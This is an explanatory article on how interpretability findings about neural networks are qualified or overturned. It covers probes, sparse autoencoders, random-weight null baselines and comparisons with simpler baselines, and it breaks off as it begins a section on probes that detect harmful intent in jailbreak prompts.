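# Common patterns in how interpretability findings were qualified or overturned

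## What interpretability findings claim, and the ways they get corrected

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose how to train a network, but they do not write the steps that the trained network carries out, and training produces millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three stages: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

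Over the past decade, researchers have reported single directions that track sentiment or refusal, small groups of components that carry out a grammatical task, and large dictionaries of human-readable features. Later work confirmed some of these findings, narrowed many and refuted others. Judging a new finding starts with identifying exactly what it claims, because an experiment can fully support one claim and barely support another that is worded almost the same way.

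### Inside a transformer

Most of the findings concern transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and other current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

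A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from some token positions to others: if a film review calls the movie "horrible" and ends with "This movie is", a head working at the final word can bring over information from "horrible". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Its individual units are the neurons. Leaving out a normalisation step, the arithmetic of layer ℓ is

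h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) is the residual stream entering the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this equation to show that the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier components have written into it. Because the parts add up, researchers can speak of one component's contribution and can take that contribution out.

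An activation is the vector of numbers at a given layer and position for a given input. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so most of these numbers don't stand for a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. However, Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough dimensions. The superposition hypothesis has led researchers to look for concepts as directions in the activation space. They project an activation onto a direction to get a single number, which they read as the strength of the concept.

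### The tools

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. High accuracy means that someone with the activations and labelled examples can recover the property.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to turn an activation h into a long list z of mostly zero values and then rebuild h from that list as D(z). Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of z towards zero. Each entry is called a latent and has its own direction and its own activation on each input. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. The training objective does not measure meaning, so the name is a separate hypothesis about what the latent represents.

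Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average over a dataset, or its value on another input. The experimenter then measures how much the model's performance drops. Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation h that lies along a direction w, by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w.

Activation patching uses two runs of the model on different inputs, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The experimenter copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the second output becomes more positive, the copied activation carried information that affects the output.

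In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates text. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a specific behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full model does on the task. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

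### Five strengths of claim

With these tools a finding can make claims of quite different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is present | An outside observer can read the property from the activations, and does clearly worse on a suitable baseline |
| The model uses it | Removing or changing the information changes the output, while comparable changes elsewhere do not |
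| These components suffice | The behaviour survives when researchers replace the activity of everything else |
| Nothing important is left out | Little of the behaviour remains unexplained, including on inputs that nobody picked for the purpose |
| The same holds in other models | The same tests give the same answers in models of other sizes and families |

The last row can apply together with any of the others. For example, a probe may work in ten models without showing whether any of them uses the information.

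Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a language model tracks the positive or negative tone of a text along a single direction. Their tests of this simple idea cover most of the table. They used GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by present standards, but the logic of the tests still applies.

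To show that sentiment is present in the activations, they used five different methods to fit a direction to short templated film reviews. In GPT-2 small the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, against less than 0.03 for a random direction. They then projected ordinary web text onto each direction and took the tokens at the two extremes. The end at which a token fell matched GPT-4's judgement of its tone 78–89% of the time, depending on the method, though nobody checked GPT-4's labels thoroughly. These results support the claim that sentiment can be read from this layer, but they don't show that the model uses it, because an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later component uses.

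To test whether the model uses the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues ran Pythia-2.8b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with human labels. They kept only reviews that the model already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. So the model does depend on something along the sentiment direction, but the size of the measured effect depends heavily on how the direction is found. In a patching experiment on Pythia-1.4b, a direction optimised for its effect on the output flipped the Treebank answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 12–17% for directions from the four simpler methods.

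The evidence on sufficiency is partial. The researchers identified nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that handle the templated film reviews, then patched this circuit at the adjective and the verb with activations from a review of the opposite tone. Patching only along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of the answers, while patching along all directions flipped 97%, so the direction carries much of what the circuit does, but far from all of it. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter test, which sets everything outside the circuit to reference values and checks whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. This is stricter because a circuit that can flip an answer may still be unable to produce one unaided.

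Completeness is harder still to show. In the sentiment study, Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction only at commas, and Treebank accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point fall from ablating it everywhere. The model had been storing the tone of a phrase at the punctuation mark that followed. The obvious explanation, that later heads look back at words such as "horrible", could have passed a test of use and still missed a large part of the mechanism. The researchers say they have probably missed more circuitry, and they looked almost entirely at attention heads rather than MLPs. Ablation can also miss components that matter, because others sometimes compensate for the one removed, so a null result does not prove that a component was idle.

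The percentages above come from three models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each test would give the same result in all three, let alone in a model hundreds of times larger. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that independently trained models learn similar algorithms, but less for the view that their internal representations converge. They also list concepts, reported since the sentiment study, that do not fit on a single line in activation space, and they treat linear directions as an approximation that works in some settings. A claim about a sentiment direction in a current frontier model would need its own evidence.

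### Four outcomes

Later work can leave a claim overturned, narrowed, reinterpreted or upheld.

An overturned claim has been refuted. If the random directions had also cut accuracy to 62%, there would be no reason to single out the sentiment direction. A narrowed claim holds in fewer cases than first stated, or only in a weaker form. The direction might work on film reviews but fail on political news, or it might be one of several routes by which the model reaches its answer. A claim is reinterpreted when the data are correct but mean something else. For example, the direction might track whether a text recommends a product, which in film reviews nearly always goes together with positive feeling, and "sentiment" would then be the wrong label. An upheld claim has passed a serious test that it could have failed.

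These verdicts apply to individual claims, so a single paper can have its presence claim upheld and its completeness claim narrowed. Some disputes also end without a winner. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism, until a third study showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable.

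Narrowing is the most common of the four because the original numbers usually hold up, and it is the claim drawn from them that needs correcting. A trained model is fixed, so anyone with the weights can put in the same text and get essentially the same activations.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, analyse that step using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the third covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. For example, if a classifier can predict from the activations at one layer whether a model will refuse a harmful request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable at that layer.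 If changing those activations changes whether the model refuses, they can say that intervening there has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result justifies calling the layer "the refusal mechanism", because another pathway might do the same job and nobody has yet shown that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.

In a pilot study by the same researchers, 53.5% of 185 scorable claims from 50 papers used language that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper described a patching experiment as finding what a component "encodes" or "the circuit" for a task. A smaller group, 12.4% of all claims, was two rungs too high, as when a paper presented a probing result as a statement about what the model represents. The rate was almost identical in the abstracts and the body of the papers, so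 lack of space in abstracts does not explain it.

The exact figure is uncertain. Language models did most of the annotation, and they agreed only moderately with one another on the size of the gap. The coding scheme also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases, the share drops to 47%. Joshi and colleagues rightly warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because the pilot measured the wording of claims and not what later happened to them. But if around half of all claims can be read as stronger than their evidence, a careful follow-up will often confirm the measurement and still narrow the claim.

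### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

People say that a finding "replicated" after exercises that test very different things.

A reproduction uses the same code and data. For the sentiment study, this would mean running the original scripts on Pythia-2.8b with the same Treebank sentences and checking that accuracy again falls to about 62%. A different result would suggest a bug, an undocumented setting or a lucky run. Getting 62% again would do little to establish what the number means. Reproduction is a more demanding test when the method involves training, as with SAEs, because quite different dictionaries can satisfy the same training objective about equally well, so a second run may not find the same latents.

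A replication tests the claim on new data or a new model, for example on product reviews instead of film reviews, or on a different model family. This tests how far the claim generalizes, so a failed replication often narrows the claim, while the original result still holds for the original data and model.

A reanalysis keeps the result and adds a new control. For example, a reanalysis of the sentiment study might strengthen the control that deletes random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction captures very little of any activation, so deleting it should do little harm regardless of what the sentiment direction does. A stronger control would delete directions that are unrelated to tone but along which the activations vary as much as they do along the sentiment direction. If accuracy then fell nearly as far, the 62% would still be correct, but it would no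 longer be good evidence that the model relies on sentiment in particular.

Finding out whether anyone has checked a given result can take some searching. Lan and colleagues note that reproductions, negative results and small counterexamples often do not fit into a paper and end up in forum posts, Discord servers, social media threads and private correspondence.

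## Check the method on a network with nothing to find

Researchers can test whether a method reports structure that isn't there by running it where the claimed structure cannot exist, such as on a network with random weights. They call the score from such a run a null baseline. If a method finds thousands of readable features in an untrained network, then finding thousands in a trained one is weak evidence about what training produced.

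### Running the comparison

The researcher first chooses what to randomise, which determines what they can learn from the comparison. They keep everything else the same, including the inputs, the amount of training for the probe or SAE, and the scoring. A single random network may score unusually high or low, so they repeat the run on many random networks. They then report the gap between the real network's score and the random networks' scores, along with how much the random networks' scores vary.

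Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. With B randomised copies of the network,

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the trained model and all 20 randomised copies fall below that. Then p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. If one copy also reaches 80%, p doubles to 0.095 and the result misses the threshold. So 20 copies are barely enough for one test. A researcher who tests each of a model's 12 layers, and divides the threshold by 12 to allow for the extra chances of a lucky result, needs at least 239.

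The p-value also does not measure the size of the gap. If every null score lies between 78% and 79%, a finding that scores slightly higher passes the test, even though networks with random weights reach nearly the same accuracy.

| What the researcher randomises | What an equally high null score means | What a clear gap leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | The inputs, the architecture or the method can produce the score without training | Whether the model uses what the method found |
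| All weights except the token embeddings | The training of the later layers adds nothing to the score | Whether those layers built the structure or only preserved what the embeddings held |
| The labels | The probe can learn arbitrary labels about as well as the real ones | Whether the model worked out the property or the input words gave it away |
| The SAE's directions | The score does not depend on learning those directions | Whether the learned directions match concepts that the model uses |

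### Saliency maps and probes

The best-known early use of the check comes from image classifiers. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it matters to the classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and redrew the maps at each step. In a second test, they trained classifiers on shuffled labels. In the first test, some methods, including plain gradients, gave clearly different maps once the weights were random. Others, notably Guided Backpropagation, still outlined the object after the upper layers were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't need a trained classifier.

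People had trusted these saliency maps because they looked right, as an outline of a bird does when the network answers "bird". The test showed that looking right is not a good reason to trust a map. Several methods passed, so the test did not refute saliency maps in general, but passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. Gradient-based maps have since run into other trouble. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the input changed the explanation but not the prediction.

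For probes, Hewitt and Liang randomised the labels instead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they took tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and built a matching control task for each. In the control task every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it, so that "dog" might be a 7 wherever it occurs. There is no grammar in these labels, and a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They defined

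selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large probe tags 96% of words correctly and scores 90% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 94% and 68%. Their selectivities are 6 and 26 points. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it can also learn 90% of an arbitrary labelling. It may have learned the real tags in much the same way, with little help from grammatical information in the model, so the linear probe's 94% is better evidence about the model.

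Hewitt and Liang found that popular multi-layer probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, had low selectivity. The control also made it less clear which of ELMo's layers represents parts of speech better. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging, but probes on the second layer were much more selective. If a probe has low selectivity, its accuracy can't settle whether the activations contain the property, which may still be present.

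### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers ran an early version of this check on SAEs, using a one-layer transformer. When the transformer had random weights, the SAE still produced many latents that respond to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The researchers could not make sense of most of the other latents, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. A commenter quotes their account in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*.

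Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the same kind of SAE on five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
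- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's usual vector.

They then scored 100 latents from each SAE automatically. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts where it was active. Then a language model, using only the description, judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activate the latent. More accurate judgments gave the latent a higher "interpretability" score.

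In many settings, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones and had similar results on the standard reconstruction measures. The match was closest in the larger models. For the smallest, random weights gave noticeably lower scores, which fits Anthropic's result. The noise control scored close to chance.

That control helps explain the other results. In a random transformer, the word "file" still enters as the same vector every time, so an SAE can devote a latent to it, and "activates on the word *file*" is an easy description to check. Random noise breaks the link between a word and its vector, and the high scores disappear. Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made much the same point about the first version of the paper. One noticed that all three sample latents from random networks in its appendix responded to single tokens.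 Another expected good SAEs on random networks to have much worse features than SAEs on real models, and thought the evaluation method was hiding the difference.

In the revised paper, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers handle more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not grow with depth. The trained and randomised networks therefore differed in a way that the usual scores don't capture. However, spread alone doesn't measure abstraction, because it was also high in the noise control, where there was nothing abstract to find.

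The choice of null also mattered. The models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained checkpoints did, probably because redrawing kept the scale of the trained weights. A researcher who used only the untrained checkpoints would have seen a larger gap and might have attributed all of it to learned concepts.

Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), which is a claim about SAEs. They later changed the title to be about the metrics, which are what the experiment tested. They accept that some SAE features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones. But a high average interpretability score is not enough to infer that the features were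 learned.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. The analysis flagged locations in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance threshold by chance.

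Méloux and colleagues ran the equivalent test on BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

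These two results probably have different causes. When someone tests many directions in many layers at the 5% level, some will correlate by chance, as happened with the salmon. Chance is a less likely explanation for the probe's success on new sentences. A random network still gives different vectors to "awful" and "wonderful", so a probe can read sentiment from its activations, but that doesn't mean the network has learned about sentiment.

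They then applied their test to three probing results, with 20 randomised models each time. For sentiment in the ordinary pretrained BERT, every layer was far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the randomised models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised models, and the effects were much smaller than when measured against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The third result was for the latitude and longitude of places, which earlier work had found to be linearly readable from language models. Méloux and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above the embeddings. The final layers of the real model did clearly better than the randomised models.

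The sentiment result does not rule out a real difference between the trained and randomised models. With 20 randomised models, one that scores well by chance is enough to make a layer fail the significance test, and the gap did widen in the later layers. For the geography result, Méloux and colleagues report that random layers made the locations harder to read than they were in the embeddings. A trained model could therefore beat that baseline just by passing the embeddings on intact, so comparing it with the embeddings themselves would be a tougher test of the claim that the model builds a map.

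Méloux and colleagues consider their own test a very low bar. They attribute false discoveries to the more general problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements. A random-weights test does not solve that problem.

### Frozen autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. One of their two experiments supports a stronger conclusion than the other.

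The first uses artificial data, where the right answer is known. They drew 3,200 random directions f_i in a space of 100 dimensions and treated these as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ b_i · c_i · f_i

b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i sets its strength. About 20 features are active at a time. In the simpler version, all features are equally common. In the more realistic version, the most common feature is active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matches the data.

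Korznikov and colleagues measured explained variance and recovery. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of reconstruction error to total variance, so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Recovery is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest SAE direction, and they counted a feature as recovered if the similarity was above 0.8.

When all features were equally common, two leading SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67% of the variance and recovered 3 features out of 3,200. In the realistic version, they explained 71%. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), almost all of them among the most frequent. The SAEs could reconstruct the data well without the true features because, with so many overlapping directions, other combinations come close to the same sum.

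The first version of the paper put the 9% in its abstract and concluded that SAEs "fail at their core task". The revision tests four designs and limits that conclusion to some of them. According to the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on the ICML 2026 website, three of the four recover 7–9%. The fourth, TopK, keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input and recovers far more. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three.

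The gap between reconstruction and recovery remains after the revision. On that second benchmark, TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89–90% of the variance, but their recovery scores were 0.64 and 0.49, respectively.

It is uncertain how far the low recovery figures carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial features are independent of one another, unlike real concepts. The artificial data are also more crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. Their language-model experiments typically have 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. Less crowding should make features easier to separate.

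The second experiment uses real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens, alongside three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. The SAE can only learn when to activate it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
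- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate a latent. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the direction that the latent writes.

They scored all of them on four metrics. The first is explained variance, and the second is an automated interpretability score similar to the one Heap and colleagues used. The third is the accuracy of a probe on the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews or French text, where guessing gives 0.50. The fourth, causal editing, swaps latent values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

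These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, leaving out interpretability:

| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

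The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline scored best on that metric, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is weaker at probing.

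The statistics in the appendix are also hard to reconcile with the word "match". Across two models, three layers, two designs and all the frozen variants, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each variant had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons can't establish that the scores are equal.

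Some of the ties are uninformative for a different reason. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the causal editing test could hardly have separated good SAEs from bad ones. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on this test, since it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. Even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at those layers. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing.

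### What a near-tie counts against

One objection to the frozen baselines is that a partly frozen SAE still learns a great deal, since all three versions train some of their parts on activations from a trained language model. The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to matching the fully trained SAE, is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 orthogonal to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly orthogonal to any given concept, so a learned component of 0.6 could easily be enough to make a latent readable and useful for edits.

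Korznikov and colleagues have a partial answer. They calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of any particular feature. They also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible new component from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This is good evidence that the probing and editing scores depend little on how well an SAE has learned its directions, though it is not evidence that a fully trained SAE has learned the wrong ones.

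So the near-ties are clearer evidence against the metrics than against SAEs. The summary posted on Hugging Face with the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reaches the same conclusion, calling the current metrics "too weak" to tell real features from random structure, though it opens by suggesting that SAEs might not be learning meaningful features at all. Korznikov and colleagues say they are not judging SAEs as a paradigm.

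The same reasoning undercuts one of their own arguments. They dismiss TopK's success on the artificial data as a product of that setup because frozen versions of TopK remain competitive on real activations. But if those metrics can't distinguish learned features from random ones, a near-tie on them can't show that TopK fails to find real features in a language model, so whether it finds them is still an open question.

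Explained variance does separate trained SAEs from frozen ones. A later paper, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), includes SAEs with random decoder directions as a control, in settings that include the image model DINOv2. In every setting, the trained SAEs reconstructed the activations better and used fewer active features. Learned directions are therefore a more efficient code for the activations, but the artificial data showed that an efficient code need not consist of the features that generated the activations.

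The revised paper recommends training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, with several seeds where possible, and comparing it with them on each metric separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail. The metrics also need checking, because Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that scoring the same SAE repeatedly gives noisy results.

Researchers have also begun to use nulls to test claims that two SAEs agree. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measures the similarity between the directions an SAE learns from different random seeds, and compares it with the similarity between random dictionaries. The comparison is needed because the nearest match to any direction in a large dictionary will be fairly close by chance. When an SAE was trained with too little compute, its reconstruction error could appear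 to have leveled off while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level.

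## Compare the method with simpler alternatives on the same task

A method can pass every test against random networks and still be unnecessary because another method does the same job more simply or with fewer resources. Researchers check for this by running the alternative, called a competing baseline, on the same task.

High accuracy from a probe on SAE latents is stronger evidence that the SAE has isolated a useful concept if simpler methods do worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on a few latents identifies spam with 95% accuracy. If logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, gets 97% on the raw activations, the SAE hasn't improved spam detection. If a program that only counts words gets 96%, it beats the probe without looking inside the model.

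### Choosing a fair competitor

A researcher who has spent months on a new method may spend an afternoon on the baseline, and the gap between the two then partly measures effort. A fair comparison needs four things:

- The same data. If one method learns from labelled examples, the other should get them too.
- The same tuning effort. Each method gets a similar number of settings to try, and the researcher picks among them without looking at the test results.
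- The same access to the model. If the new method reads every token of a prompt, a baseline that reads only the last one has a handicap.
- At least one competitor that doesn't look inside the model, such as a prompt, a keyword search or a classifier that sees only the text.

A method and its baselines often can't be matched exactly on data and compute. An SAE trains on a huge amount of unlabeled text, while a linear probe needs labels but very little compute. So it helps to run several baselines and state what data, labels and compute each one used.

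### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Nobody knows the full set of concepts a language model uses, so an SAE's latents can't be checked against it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, training probes. They expected SAEs to help when the training data are poor, because a probe on raw activations can fit accidental patterns across thousands of dimensions. A probe limited to a few concept-like latents should have fewer such patterns to fit.

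They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each prompt, they took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model from 2024, and passed it through an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on those. They applied five kinds of baseline to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They chose the settings for each baseline from ten options.

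The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. To avoid rewarding lucky picks, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who must choose a method before seeing the test data. They picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, recorded its AUC on the test data, and did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without:

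gain = test AUC with SAE probes available − test AUC without them

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. This was expected because an SAE loses some information and good data leave little for it to improve. The harder conditions were therefore a better test of whether SAE probes help.

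| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | Positives make up 5% to 95% of examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | An SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | Test prompts of a different kind, on 8 datasets | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

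For the last two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and would have been a poor guide.

One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase at all, so it represented something narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms", suggests.

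Some design choices favour the baselines and others favour the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and an SAE might capture some concepts more cleanly at another layer. Offering several SAE probes at once also made it more likely that one would score best on validation data by luck and then do worse on test data. But the researchers chose which SAEs to use partly by their test scores on the ordinary datasets, which helps the SAEs a little. The baselines also won when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, so the selection procedure did not cause the negative result.

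### Gains that disappeared

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find an advantage and looked into why. The biological weapons dataset may have been unusual, since SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets Kantamneni and colleagues tested. Bricken and colleagues' baseline may also have been too weak.

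Bricken and colleagues let the SAE probe use the whole prompt by taking each latent's highest activation on any token. This makes sense for a latent, because a high value anywhere suggests that the concept came up in the prompt. They treated the baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations. But a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works poorly. The comparison was therefore unfair to the baseline, even though both methods used the same pooling.

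When they pooled the SAE latents over the whole prompt and let the baselines read only the last token, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that could use the whole prompt properly. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = softmax_t(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, q sets how much weight each token gets, and v reads the property from the activation. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines included this probe and both the SAE methods and the baselines could use either pooling or the last token.

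The result was similar when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. CoLA is a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent activated on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as grammatical, and most of those were mislabeled. Ordinary logistic regression led to the same conclusion. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that activates mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, and the researchers discovered that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have learned this from logistic regression too, because when they ran that classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

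The SAEs still had some advantages. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate overall. In both cases, the researchers also used the SAE first and found the baseline once they knew what to look for. They note that websites with ready-made latent descriptions make such searches easier, and that an SAE can separate several independent features, while a single classifier gives only one.

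### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a single task that matters for safety. They trained probes to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak (wording meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

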